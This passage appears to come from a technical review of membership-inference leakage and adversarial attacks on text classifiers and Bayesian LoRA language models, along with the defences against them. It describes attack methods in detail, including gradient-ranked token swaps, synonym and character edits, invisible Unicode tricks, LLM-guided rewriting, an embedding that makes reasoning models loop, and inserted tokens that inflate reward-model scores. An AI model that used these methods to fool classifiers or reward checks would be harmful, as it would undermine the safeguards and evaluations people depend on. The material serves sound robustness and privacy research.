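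The generative classifiers leaked more, although the standard deviations for their attacks were mostly 0.13 or higher. Raw scores should leak at least as much as probabilities, but the label-first row appears to show the opposite, though the last column probably covers a different mix of model sizes from the others. Against label-first classifiers, the raw-score attack had an AUC of 0.54 with one layer and 0.84 with twelve.

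Makroo and colleagues also made a more informative comparison, in which only the output changed. They trained generative models with the label after the text. Such a model can classify in one pass by predicting the label, or it can score the whole sequence once for each label. The trained attack had an AUC of 0.55 against one-pass classification and 0.95 against whole-sequence scoring. In principle both methods give the same label probabilities, so nearly all the extra leakage must come from the probability of the text itself. The label-last models had memorised a lot. On all five datasets where Makroo and colleagues measured it, training and test texts differed more in probability under these models than under label-first ones. Yet the label-last models leaked little when they output only label probabilities.

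Label-first classifiers leak membership information even through normalised probabilities, probably because small per-token effects add up. Suppose training on a 25-token text raises each token's log-probability by 0.2 nats more after the correct label than after a wrong one. Over the whole text, the difference is 5 nats, which multiplies the odds in favour of the correct label by about 148. Softmax can't remove this effect because the increase differs between labels.

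The figures have some weaknesses. The non-members came from official test sets, as in Novak and Abusaqer's study, though that choice is unlikely to produce an AUC of 0.95. Makroo and colleagues trained the encoder for 30 passes and the label-first models for up to 100 with early stopping, so the designs may not have overfitted equally. They also report no true-positive rates at low false-positive rates.

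The ranking of generative above discriminative classifiers is not evidence about Bayesian models, but the argument about outputs still applies to them. An encoder doesn't compute a probability for the text, but a Bayesian encoder produces a model-uncertainty score, which plays a similar role because it depends more on how familiar the text is than on which label fits it. Publishing that score could reveal membership in the same way, though probably less strongly, since encoders aren't trained to predict the text. Makroo and colleagues did not measure this, because they tested no ensembles or models fine-tuned with LoRA.

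### Calibration and the level of disclosure

Zhu and colleagues worked out how the published output affects LiRA, the attack that compares the target's score with those of reference models. They considered three outputs: the full vector of probabilities, the probability of the true label alone, and a prediction set. They assumed that the probability vectors from models trained on different datasets follow a Dirichlet distribution, a flexible family for numbers that sum to 1. The distribution fit well on two image datasets, and they left text to later work.

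The attacker's advantage then depends on data uncertainty, on how much the probabilities vary between training runs, and on overconfidence. Zhu and colleagues define overconfidence as

$$\Delta = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[p] - p^*}{p^*}$$

where $p^*$ is the true label's real probability and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[p]$ is the average probability it gets from models trained on the record. In their main simulation $p^*$ is 0.5 and $\Delta$ is 0.2, so models that trained on the record give its label 0.6 on average. Their formulas limit the attacker's advantage to 0.75 with the full vector of ten probabilities and 0.46 with the true label's probability alone. These limits are loose. Calculating directly from the same distributions gives a best possible advantage of about 0.18 with the true label's probability. Zhu and colleagues used a weak form of Pinsker's inequality, and the standard form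 would halve both limits. Their simulations support the direction of the effects: leakage rises with overconfidence and falls as either kind of uncertainty grows.

This does not show that Bayesian models leak less. Zhu and colleagues use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean the variation between models trained on different data, which makes the target harder for an attacker to predict, rather than a score that the model outputs. Bayesian averaging would probably reduce both overconfidence and this variation. The first change lowers the limit and the second raises it. In their formula for the true label's probability, cutting the standard deviation of a non-member's score from 0.22 to 0.15 raises the limit from 0.46 to 0.67. If overconfidence also falls by half, the limit drops to 0.33. Better calibration therefore protects members only if overconfidence falls faster than the variation between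 models.

### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction uses held-out records to choose the cut-off for a prediction set, so that the set contains the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Cresswell (2025) argues in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that uncertainty estimates give attackers more information, and cites Zhu and colleagues as showing that an attacker with prediction sets succeeds more often. Sets help an attacker who would otherwise see no output, but Zhu and colleagues found that sets leaked less than the true label's probability, which leaked less than the full probability vector. Replacing probabilities with sets should therefore improve privacy. Zhu and colleagues did not test an attacker who sees only the top label, so it is unclear how much more a set reveals.

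In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, the cut-off that revealed most about membership was about 0.6. At most one label can have a probability that high, so the set shows only whether the model is fairly sure. Under their assumptions, the true label is in the set for about 53% of members and 35% of non-members. An attacker who wants a false-positive rate of 1% has to ignore most of these positives at random, and so identifies only about 1.5% of members. With the exact probability, the attacker could set a stricter threshold and identify about 3.5%. Adding randomness to which labels enter the set lowered the attacker's advantage, eventually to zero, but a set chosen almost at random is also useless to other users.

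Conformal prediction also creates a second group of people to protect, those whose held-out records determine the cut-off. Differentially private training protects the training records but not the held-out ones. Cresswell notes that a service can compute the cut-off privately too, but the added noise means larger prediction sets for the same coverage.

### The cost of publishing less

Makroo and colleagues advise services to publish probabilities instead of raw scores. Users who want only a label lose nothing, because softmax keeps everything needed to choose one. Users of a Bayesian model lose much more, because they use the model to learn when to distrust it, which Cresswell gives as the reason for quantifying uncertainty at all. Rezaei and colleagues object on similar grounds to defences that distort confidence scores. If users need accurate confidence, the distortion harms them, and if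 they don't, the service might as well publish only the label.

A service can keep some of the benefit by using its uncertainty internally. It could compute model uncertainty from all the weight samples, answer when the uncertainty is low, and otherwise refer the case to a person. The attacker then sees only a label or a referral, which reveals no more than the uncertainty score would. The user can't tell whether the model was slightly or very unsure, which matters less for sorting news stories than for a doctor deciding whether to order another test. Referrals still leak something if the service rarely refers its training records, and an attacker who submits many altered copies of a text can find out how close it lies to the cut-off.

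Withholding outputs also doesn't change what the weights contain. Makroo and colleagues' label-last classifiers had memorised their training texts, although their label probabilities made them look nearly safe. Anyone who obtains a Bayesian model's weights can compute every output in the table, including those the provider withheld.

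## How adversarial attacks work when the input is tokens

Attacks on text and image classifiers solve the same optimisation problem, which is to find the most damaging input within a set of permitted changes. For an image, that set is a small box around the original pixels, and every point in the box is a valid image. The permitted changes to a text instead form a discrete list of other texts, with no valid inputs between them.

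### Why a step in embedding space isn't an edit

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The loss has a gradient with respect to that vector, so the projected-gradient attack works on embeddings as it does on pixels. But the attack produces a vector, and an attacker who can only submit text needs a token whose embedding is that vector.

In an invented example with two-dimensional embeddings, a classifier reads a film review containing the word "slow", whose embedding is (0, 0). The attacker may replace it with "leisurely" at (3, 0), "unhurried" at (1, 1) or "gradual" at (0, 1). A gradient-sign step of 0.3 moves the embedding to (0.3, 0.3). The nearest token is still "slow", at a distance of 0.42, and the next nearest is "gradual", at 0.76, so rounding to the nearest token undoes the attack.

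Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, attacked models that write out their reasoning before answering. They optimised a single embedding, placed in front of a maths problem, to make the model write "Wait" or "But" after each step. On 50 school maths problems, every answer from a model with eight billion weights reached the 4,000-token limit, compared with 2% of answers without the embedding. The attack stopped working when they replaced the embedding with that of the nearest real token.

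They tried several fixes. They added random noise during the optimisation so that the solution would still work after being moved. The optimisation succeeded even with noise ten times as large as the typical spread of values in the model's embedding table, but the result failed after rounding. They also tried rounding every 300 steps and then continuing the optimisation. The loss recovered each time but jumped again at the next rounding, and the jumps did not shrink. Finally, they wrote the vector into the model's embedding table under a trigger token. This works, but it requires control of the model's weights, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

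The experiments show that the nearest token is a poor choice, but another token might still work. An attacker with only one position to fill could test every token in the vocabulary.

Text also lacks a distance measure that matches human judgement of similarity. Limiting how much each pixel can change is a crude but usable way to keep an image looking the same, but the number of changed tokens is a poor guide to whether a text keeps its meaning. Changing "good" to "bad" in a review is a one-word edit that reverses the meaning, while a typing error in every second word changes far more tokens and leaves the meaning clear. Embedding distance is no better a guide. Word vectors learned from context often place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together because they appear in similar sentences. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification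 through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* that a ball around a text in embedding space also contains points that correspond to no meaningful text.

Attackers therefore combine several rough limits. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) limits the number of substitutes per word, the share of words changed, and the number of queries. It also requires a minimum similarity between the original and altered texts, measured with a separate model that turns sentences into vectors.

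### Scoring every swap with one gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, consider only real tokens and use the gradient to rank them. If position $i$ holds token $a$ with embedding $e_a$, the estimated change in the loss $L$ from putting token $b$ there is

$$\text{score}(i, a \to b) = (e_b - e_a)^\top\, \nabla_{e_i} L$$

HotFlip estimates how much swapping one token for another would change the loss. It represents each position as a vector with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other token, then subtracts the derivative of the loss with respect to the current token's entry from the derivative with respect to the new token's entry. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient at every position, and multiplying these gradients by the embedding matrix gives the scores of all possible swaps. Computing the losses exactly would take one forward pass per swap,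 or about 1.5 million passes for a 50-token text and a vocabulary of 30,000.

The score treats the loss as a flat plane, although a swap can jump a long way across a curved surface. In the example with "slow", suppose that the loss at embedding $(x, y)$ is

$$L = 0.4 + 0.2x + 0.2y - 0.1x^2$$

The gradient at "slow" is then (0.2, 0.2), and the classifier gives the right one of two labels a probability of $e^{-0.4} = 0.67$.

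| Substitute | Embedding | Score | Actual change in loss | Probability of the right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leisurely | (3, 0) | +0.6 | −0.3 | 0.905 |
| unhurried | (1, 1) | +0.4 | +0.3 | 0.497 |
| gradual | (0, 1) | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.549 |

The score ranks "leisurely" first, but that swap makes the classifier more confident in the right answer. "Unhurried" is the only substitute that changes the label. Attacks therefore usually use the score only to make a shortlist, then run the model on each shortlisted text and keep the one with the highest actual loss. Here a shortlist of two is enough.

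The number of possible texts grows quickly when an attacker may make more than one edit. A 50-word text with 10 substitutes per word has 500 versions with one edit. With two edits, it has

$$\binom{50}{2} \times 10^2 = 1{,}225 \times 100 = 122{,}500$$

versions, and with three it has 19.6 million. If every word may change, there are $11^{50}$, or about $10^{52}$. Ebrahimi and colleagues search this space with a beam. They keep the ten best partly edited texts, compute the gradient at each, extend each with one more edit, and repeat. Two edits then take about 20 forward and backward passes. The beam can miss two edits that work only in combination, because neither looks promising alone.

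### Turning mixtures into tokens

Attackers can also start with a continuous solution and make it discrete gradually. Each position holds a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and the model reads the weighted average of the token embeddings. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used this method on process reward models, which score the steps of a mathematical solution and help to train other models. They searched for $k$ extra tokens $\mathbf{e}$ that would raise the scores of flawed solutions by maximising

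$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} R(s_m, \mathbf{e}) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{k} H[p_i]$$

where $n$ is the number of flawed solutions, $R(s_m, \mathbf{e})$ is the model's score for solution $s_m$ once the extra tokens are added, and $H[p_i]$ is the entropy of the mixture at position $i$. Changing the weight $\lambda$ over the run pushes each mixture towards a single token, whose entropy is zero.

The table shows the average score of flawed solutions before and after the attack, and how much the same tokens changed the scores on problems the attack had not used.

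| Reward model | Before | After | Change on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion weights | 0.237 | 0.954 (100 tokens) | +0.619 |
| Skywork, 7 billion weights | 0.287 | 0.352 (50 tokens) | +0.070 |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights | 0.658 | 0.437 (100 tokens) | −0.042 |

The scores of the two families aren't comparable, because the models learned different tasks. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the larger Skywork model resists the attack because of its size, and that Qwen resists because it scores a solution by its weakest step, so raising one step's score tends to lower another's. Alternatively, the optimiser may have failed, as the gradient attacks did in the image experiments that Feng and colleagues corrected. Even when an attack ends below its starting score, harmful sequences may still exist.

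### Ranking words and trying synonyms

Many attacks on text classifiers use only the probabilities the model returns, not gradients. Li and colleagues describe two steps. The attacker first ranks the words by importance, often by removing each in turn and measuring how far the probability of the right label falls. The attacker then works down the ranking, trying each word's synonyms and keeping the most damaging one, until the label changes. If removing "charming" from a review cuts the probability of "positive" from 0.80 to 0.55, and removing any other word barely changes it, the attacker starts by trying synonyms of "charming".

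This greedy search changes each word at most once, so it needs about 50 × 10 = 500 queries for the 50-word text with 10 substitutes per word. On AG News, a set of short news stories on four topics, Li and colleagues allowed 50 substitutes per word and changes to at most 30% of the words in a story. Three such attacks cut the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT classifier from 94.5% to between 19.1% and 27.2%, using fewer than 340 queries per story on average.

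The attacks differ mostly in where the synonyms come from. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) compared four of them on 1,000 news stories and 1,000 Yelp reviews. The sentence similarity in the table is a cosine, which is 1 for identical vectors.

| Attack | Source of substitutes | Other limits | Success on news | Success on reviews |
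|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest words, in vectors adjusted to separate opposites | Word similarity at least 0.5, sentence similarity at least 0.878 | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| PWWS | WordNet, a dictionary of synonyms | None | 65.0% | 92.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 48 words that BERT predicts for the position | Sentence similarity at least 0.2, at most 40% of words changed | 79.4% | 93.5% |
| BAE | 50 words that BERT predicts for the position | Sentence similarity at least 0.936 | 14.3% | 31.5% |

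### Changing characters

Character edits rely on readers' tolerance of spelling mistakes. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a news classifier that reads text letter by letter. In a story about the township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. Across the stories they tested, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. The classifier builds each word's representation from its letters, so a single change can move that representation close to an unrelated word's. For example, when an edit turned "local" into "loral", the nearest neighbour of "loral" was "moral".

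Paid annotators' median accuracy at naming the topic fell only from 87.49% to 85.71% on the altered stories. Training the classifier on attacked stories reduced the attack's success rate from 98% to 69%.

Some edits are invisible to a reader because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes characters with no width and letters from different alphabets that look identical, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". The word looks the same, but the model receives different tokens, often short fragments that rarely appeared together in its training data. Software can remove most of these characters or convert them to a standard form before the text reaches the model, just as a spelling checker can repair many ordinary typing errors.

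Cleaning the input is harder when the added marks belong to the language. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, tested five classifiers of Arabic tweets, all based on BERT or similar models. Adding diacritics, the small marks that show vowels, cut the accuracy of some models by 92%. The tweets in the dataset had no diacritics, so the classifiers had not seen them in fine-tuning. Removing every diacritic before classification would probably stop much of the attack, although different vowels can give an Arabic word a different meaning. Changing conjunctions cut accuracy by up to 58%, and paraphrasing whole sentences cut it by 76% on average.

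### When the attacker sees only the label

The boundary attack and HopSkipJump don't carry over to text. An attacker can instead replace many words at random until the label changes, then restore the original words one at a time, keeping each restoration only if the label is still wrong. Checking six substituted words once takes six queries, and the version the attacker keeps is always misclassified.

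Language models can now write the altered text. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, two models from 2024 that were prompted to classify messages. In each round, one model explained why the target had given its answer, a second turned the explanation into instructions, a third rewrote the message, and a fourth judged whether the rewrite was similar enough to the original. The attack could revise the text for up to eight more rounds. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 47% to 97% of messages, depending on the dataset, at an average of $0.07 per message. When GPT-4o rewrote messages to fool Llama-3-70B, the success rate was 48% to 93%.

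An earlier attack without this guidance, which asked a language model to insert typing errors, swap synonyms or paraphrase, succeeded at most 1.15% of the time on either target. BERT had lost most of its accuracy to simple word swaps, so larger models may well be much harder to fool with small edits. But the gap overstates the difference between the models, because the attacks on BERT searched through hundreds of queries per text and the unguided attack didn't search in the same way.

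The success of guided rewriting depends heavily on the judge of similarity, because a rewritten hateful message may get past the classifier only because it is no longer hateful. Sultana and colleagues read the output of a simpler version of their attack on spam and found that many rewrites were much shorter than the original and kept only fragments of it, yet Llama-3-70B had rated them highly similar.

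### Whether the altered text means the same

Hauser and colleagues argue that most synonym attacks fail to preserve meaning. They showed crowd workers 100 substitutions from each of four attacks, each with a few words of context, and asked whether the change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The share of substitutions that scored above 5 (somewhat agree) was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

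They counted an attack as valid only if every substitution in it was valid. If a share $q$ of substitutions is valid and a share $p(i)$ of attacks makes $i$ substitutions, the share of valid attacks is about

$$\sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

If each substitution is valid with probability $q = 0.24$, independently of the others, an attack with one substitution is valid 24% of the time, one with two 5.8% and one with three 1.4%. Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and about 1% of BAE's are valid, meaning that they preserve the meaning of the text. They calculated these figures by multiplying ratings of single words as if they were independent, and no one rated the complete altered texts. They expect this method to overestimate validity, because a reader is less likely to accept several changes at once.

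One reply is that the test is too strict for classification, where only the right label has to stay the same. If an edit moves the match in a football report from Tuesday to Thursday, the meaning changes but the report is still about sport, so a classifier that now labels it business news has made a mistake. Ebrahimi and colleagues applied this standard to their character edits when they asked people for the topic. The reply is weaker for sentiment, where a small change in meaning can change the correct label.

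A second reply is that these attacks stop at the first text that fools the model, valid or not. The estimate covers only the examples they found, and a text with an invalid adversarial example may also have a valid one. TextFooler succeeded on 85% of news stories. If 4% of those successes are valid, it found valid examples for about 3.4% of the stories, and a careful attacker could exploit at least that share.

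Searches with strict limits suggest that swapping one or two words fools a classifier on only a small share of sentences. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required near-synonyms of the same part of speech and left very common words alone, their attack on a sentiment classifier succeeded on only 41 sentences, 2% of those the classifier had labeled correctly. When Hauser and colleagues required every substitute to have a word similarity of at least 0.5 to the original, success rates on news also fell, from 65% to 16% for PWWS, from 79% to 21% for BERT-Attack and from 14% to 0.3% for BAE. TextFooler already had that limit and still succeeded 85% of the time.

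They also proposed a defence that trains the classifier on randomly altered texts, then combines its predictions on eight randomly altered copies of each input. TextFooler's success rate on news fell to 52% with the training alone and to 3.9% when the predictions were also combined. They describe combining predictions as reverting successful attacks, which suggests that TextFooler searched against the classifier without that step. An adaptive attack that averaged over the random copies might do much better.

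### What a finite set offers the defender

A finite set of permitted texts gives a defender something that no image classifier's owner has: the option of checking every input. If an attacker may make two edits to the 50-word text, running the model on all 122,500 versions proves whether any of them changes the label. For larger sets, researchers look for a bound that covers every version at once. The usual set, which *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) also adopts, is

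$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{adv}}(x) = \{\langle w'_1, \dots, w'_N\rangle \;:\; w'_i \in S(w_i) \cup \{w_i\}\}$$

where $S(w_i)$ holds the nearest neighbours of word $w_i$ in embedding space. That work limits how fast a model's output can change as its input moves. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, extend it by also limiting how fast that rate of change itself can vary. If an embedding moves by $\delta$, they prove that output $i$ changes by at most

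$$\sum_j \mathcal{M}_{ij}|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} \mathcal{T}_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ bounds the first derivatives and $\mathcal{T}$ the second derivatives, over all inputs. They add both to the training loss, so that the network learns to keep them small.

The formula is correct, but the second term weakens the guarantee, because $\mathcal{M}$ already bounds the slope everywhere and the first term is enough by itself. Suppose two coordinates each move by 0.4, with slope bounds of 0.5 and 0.25, and every entry of $\mathcal{T}$ is 0.2. The first term is 0.3 and the second is 0.064. If the right label leads by 0.35, the first term is small enough to prove that the label can't change, but the sum, 0.364, is too large. A second-order bound would help if it used the actual slope at the input instead of the worst slope anywhere.

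Bouri and colleagues report that their method gives 90.7% "certified" accuracy for a convolutional network that sorts questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics, 23.4 points above the first-order method. But this is the accuracy under one particular synonym attack, so it is not a guarantee against other attacks. It also counts only questions that the network already classified correctly, and accuracy on unaltered questions was 63.3%, compared with 72.8% for the first-order method. The network therefore withstood the attack on about 57% of all questions. If the first-order method's 67.3% is defined the same way, that method withstood the attack on 49%, and the real gain is about eight points. If the 67.3% counts all questions, the new method did worse. A recurrent network on film reviews lost less accuracy on unaltered text, falling from 89.1% with standard training to 88.4%.

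Randomised smoothing gives guarantees without looking inside the model. It classifies many random versions of a text and takes a vote. Suppose each version of a 20-word text keeps four random words and hides the rest. If an attacker changes $d$ words, a version is unaffected when none of its four visible words is among them, so the attacker can shift the vote by at most

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{20-d}{4} \Big/ \binom{20}{4}$$

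Changing one word can lower the winning label's share of the vote by at most 20 percentage points, changing two by 37 and changing three by 51. With two labels, the winner must keep more than half the vote, so it needs more than 70% to guarantee safety against one change and more than 87% against two. No vote is large enough to guarantee safety against three. This method averages over versions of the input, whereas a Bayesian model averages over weights.

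*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) fills the hidden positions with synonyms and discards versions whose meaning drifts too far. With ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier, it reports that predictions are safe against an average of 1.58 changed words on film-review sentences and 3.51 on news stories, compared with 1.24 and 2.78 when the hidden words are not filled in. The *CluCERT* figures are probably overestimates. The proof needs the filled-in words to depend only on the visible ones, but the method picks synonyms of the hidden words, which the attacker may have changed. The method also multiplies $\Delta$ by a stability factor between 0 and 1, and any factor below 1 enlarges the guarantee. Finally, the guarantee applies to a trimmed text that keeps only the words a language model considers important, and an attacker's edits could change which words are kept.

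Deleting words at random, instead of hiding them, extends the guarantee to attackers who insert or remove tokens. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) vary the deletion rate with text length, since a long text can lose more words and still make sense. They report that the number of texts covered by a typical guarantee rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Because this number grows very fast with each edit, the increase corresponds to only five or six more substitutions for a 50-token text and a vocabulary of 30,000.

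The value of a guarantee over a list of synonyms depends on the list. Li and colleagues point out that nearly all the certified defences they reviewed assume that the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use. The list may also contain words that change the meaning. *ProCerDCL* (2026), which certifies classifiers against random swaps among each token's ten nearest neighbours, does not claim that the swaps preserve meaning.

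A proof of safety for a whole ball in embedding space covers every token inside the ball, so it needs no list of them. La Malfa and colleagues used this to show that some film reviews kept their label no matter which single word an attacker replaced or what replaced it. But the proof must also cover the points between tokens, so a text can fail the test because of a point that corresponds to no token.

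Such proofs are hard for transformers because attention multiplies pairs of uncertain numbers. If $Q$ and $K$ both lie between 0 and 1, then $Q$ and $K$ are each a valid upper bound on $QK$. For $Q = 0.9$ and $K = 0.2$, the true product is 0.18, while the first bound gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.2. An earlier method always used the same bound, and the resulting looseness builds up from layer to layer until the proof fails on texts that are in fact safe. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) chooses between the bounds case by case or optimises a blend of them, which gave tighter results on most of 1,400 tests. The largest model verified was TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT.

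## Comparing Bayesian and ordinary text models under attack

Current Bayesian text models usually keep the pretrained weights fixed and treat only the LoRA update as random. No published study appears to have run both membership inference and adversarial attacks on such a model and on an ordinary model with the same base and training data, as Galinkin did with image classifiers. Predictions therefore have to rest on how Bayesian LoRA works and on related evidence.

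### How Bayesian LoRA learns and predicts

An ordinary LoRA layer adds a trained update $BA$ to its frozen weights $W_0$. Bayesian LoRA by backpropagation (BLoB), the method that later ones try to beat, replaces each entry of $A$ with a bell curve. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, write a draw from it as

$$W = W_0 + B\,(A_\mu + A_\sigma \cdot \epsilon), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

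where $A_\mu$ holds the centres of the curves and $A_\sigma$ their spreads. Each training step draws a fresh $\epsilon$, runs a batch of records $\mathcal{D}_t$ through the resulting model, and adjusts $B$, $A_\mu$ and $A_\sigma$ to lower

$$-\log p(\mathcal{D}_t \mid W) + \beta\,\text{KL}\left(q(A)\,\|\,p(A)\right)$$

The first term is the usual loss. The second measures how far the learned distribution $q$ is from the prior $p$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The second term grows without limit as a spread in $q$ shrinks to zero, so a spread stays wide unless narrowing it lowers the usual loss by more than it raises the weighted second term. The model typically predicts by averaging over ten draws from $q$.

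BLoB can add millions of trained parameters. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues add only about 1,000 for a whole model by using $W_0 + B\,\text{diag}(s)\,A$, where only the short vector $s$ is random. It has one entry per unit of LoRA rank, usually eight per layer, and each entry needs a centre and a spread. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) introduce DALorRA in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*. It puts random on/off switches in the same position as $s$ and learns how often each should be on. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, make both $A$ and $B$ random and generate each from a small random matrix.

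The table compares three of these methods on WinoGrande-Small, a set of two-choice commonsense questions with 640 training examples. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The first two rows are for Llama-3.1-8B, and the last is for the older Llama-2-7B.

| Method | Extra trained numbers | Prediction time against ordinary LoRA | Calibration error, ordinary → Bayesian |
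|---|---|---|---|
| BLoB | 2.1 million | about 10 times (10 draws) | 17.0 → 8.8 |
| DALorRA | 520 | 6 to 8 times (10 draws) | 17.0 → 7.8 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.42 million | 2.8 times (4 draws) | 30.8 → 4.9 |

Bayesian-LoRA took 1.23 times as long to train as ordinary LoRA, and DALorRA took less time than ordinary LoRA. Most of the extra computation happens at prediction, so both methods have a faster mode that replaces the random weights with their averages and runs the model once. In that mode the model has one fixed set of weights, so it is an ordinary model that had Bayesian training.

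### What the benchmarks measure

The main experiments behind these methods measure accuracy, calibration and the computation required, partly on questions unlike the training data. They include neither membership inference nor adversarial attacks. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), the broadest benchmark, also includes neither. Its closest test to an attack adds random noise to medical images shown to a model that reads both images and text, and random noise is much milder than a change chosen to do harm. Accuracy fell sharply for every method, though the Bayesian versions stayed more uncertain about their wrong answers than ordinary fine-tuning did.

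The calibration gains are also not unique to Bayesian methods. Samplawski and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which divides an ordinary model's raw scores by one constant, was competitive with two leading Bayesian methods on a standard question set. In Lin and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling had a much higher calibration error than their method on WinoGrande-Small (12.8 versus 4.9), but a lower one on a set of harder science questions (4.6 versus 9.2).

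Temperature scaling hides nothing from an attacker who sees the probabilities. If an ordinary classifier gives a member's label a probability of 0.99, the odds are 99 to 1. Dividing the raw scores by 2 takes the square root of the odds, which lowers the published probability to 0.91, but the attacker can square the published odds to recover 99 to 1. A lower calibration error therefore doesn't show that a model hides its training data any better, and a Bayesian method has to beat a temperature-scaled model before we can attribute a privacy gain to its distribution over weights.

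A Bayesian version could probably change leakage most when the fine-tuning set is small. When Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned a model with eight billion weights on increasingly large versions of WinoGrande, the Bayesian methods gave better uncertainty estimates on the smaller versions, but this advantage disappeared as the training set grew. On the small version, ordinary fine-tuning raised test accuracy from 51% to 76% but also raised test loss from 1.66 to 2.61. For the loss to rise along with accuracy, the model must have been very confident in some of its wrong answers, and overconfidence helps the membership attacker.

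### Abstaining under attack

*Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) is perhaps the closest thing to a matched test on text. Varshney and colleagues fine-tuned BERT classifiers that could decline to answer when unsure, and compared the highest probability from a single pass with the averaged prediction from Monte Carlo dropout as measures of confidence. They scored each measure by the error rate on answered questions, averaged over all levels of abstention. Dropout lowered this score by 0.28 points on ordinary test questions about whether one sentence follows from another, but raised it by 1.76 points on adversarial sets of paired questions that look like duplicates. They explain that the individual passes were so often wrong on the adversarial sets that averaging them made the confidence estimate worse.

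Those adversarial sets were fixed collections of tricky sentences, so nobody was searching for the weak points of either version. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), which studies privacy and adversarial robustness together in non-Bayesian low-rank language models, also uses a ready-made set of altered texts. It measures robustness by the drop in accuracy from clean to altered texts, which can be misleading. A model that falls from 95% to 60% loses 35 points and one that falls from 80% to 50% loses 30, but the first is still more accurate under attack.

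Attacks succeed much more often when the target model's own answers guide the search. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked Jev, a commercial language model that returns a decision and a confidence score instead of text. On a sample of 465 attacks, the first attempt flipped 13.1% of correct decisions, and a search guided by Jev's answers flipped 43.2%. In the full test, swapping in synonyms flipped 9.1%, while inserting a plausible but invalid argument for a wrong answer flipped 77.2%.

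Hu and colleagues then simulated a service that acts on any decision with a confidence of at least 0.8 and sends the rest to a person. They tested it on questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently before the attack. Without an attack, 99.4% of these decisions passed the threshold again and none was wrong. Under attack, 58.7% passed and 23.5% of those were wrong, so about 14% of the attacked requests led to a wrong automatic action. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced the share of automatic decisions that were wrong to 7.9%, but only 37.7% of requests were then automated.

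Jev is not Bayesian, as far as its description goes. I don't expect disagreement between weight samples from Bayesian LoRA would have done much to expose the invalid arguments.

Every weight sample processes the inserted argument through the same frozen base model. If the argument misleads the base model, the probability of the right answer may fall from 0.95 to 0.10 in all ten samples. The average would then be confidently wrong, with zero disagreement among the samples.

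An attacker can also target a model's stated confidence. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, prompted language models to give a confidence figure for their answers, then edited the questions to lower it. Average confidence fell by up to 30%, and many answers changed. Most of the defences the researchers tested didn't work.

Research on images shows why a test of abstention has to include an attack designed to defeat it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes a detector that flags an image when the model's predictions vary across dropout passes. The detector caught 75% of the images from one strong attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR, but an attack designed to evade it succeeded 98% of the time.

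### Searching for token swaps against an averaged prediction

If the averaged gradient were zero, as in the limit that Carbone and colleagues' theorem describes, a gradient-based attack would score every token swap zero and have no basis for shortlisting any of them. The swaps could still worsen the model's predictions, since each one moves the embedding a finite distance.

Suppose a classifier has two labels and two weight samples, and let $x$ be how far a word swap moves one embedding. The log-odds of the right label are $2.2 + 3x - 4x^2$ under the first sample and $2.2 - 3x - 4x^2$ under the second. At the original word, $x = 0$, both samples give the right label a probability of 0.90, and their slopes of +3 and −3 cancel, so the averaged probability has zero slope. A step to $x = 0.1$ lowers the average only to 0.89. But if the nearest synonym lies at $x = 1$, the two samples give the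 right label probabilities of 0.77 and 0.01, which average to 0.39, and the predicted label changes.

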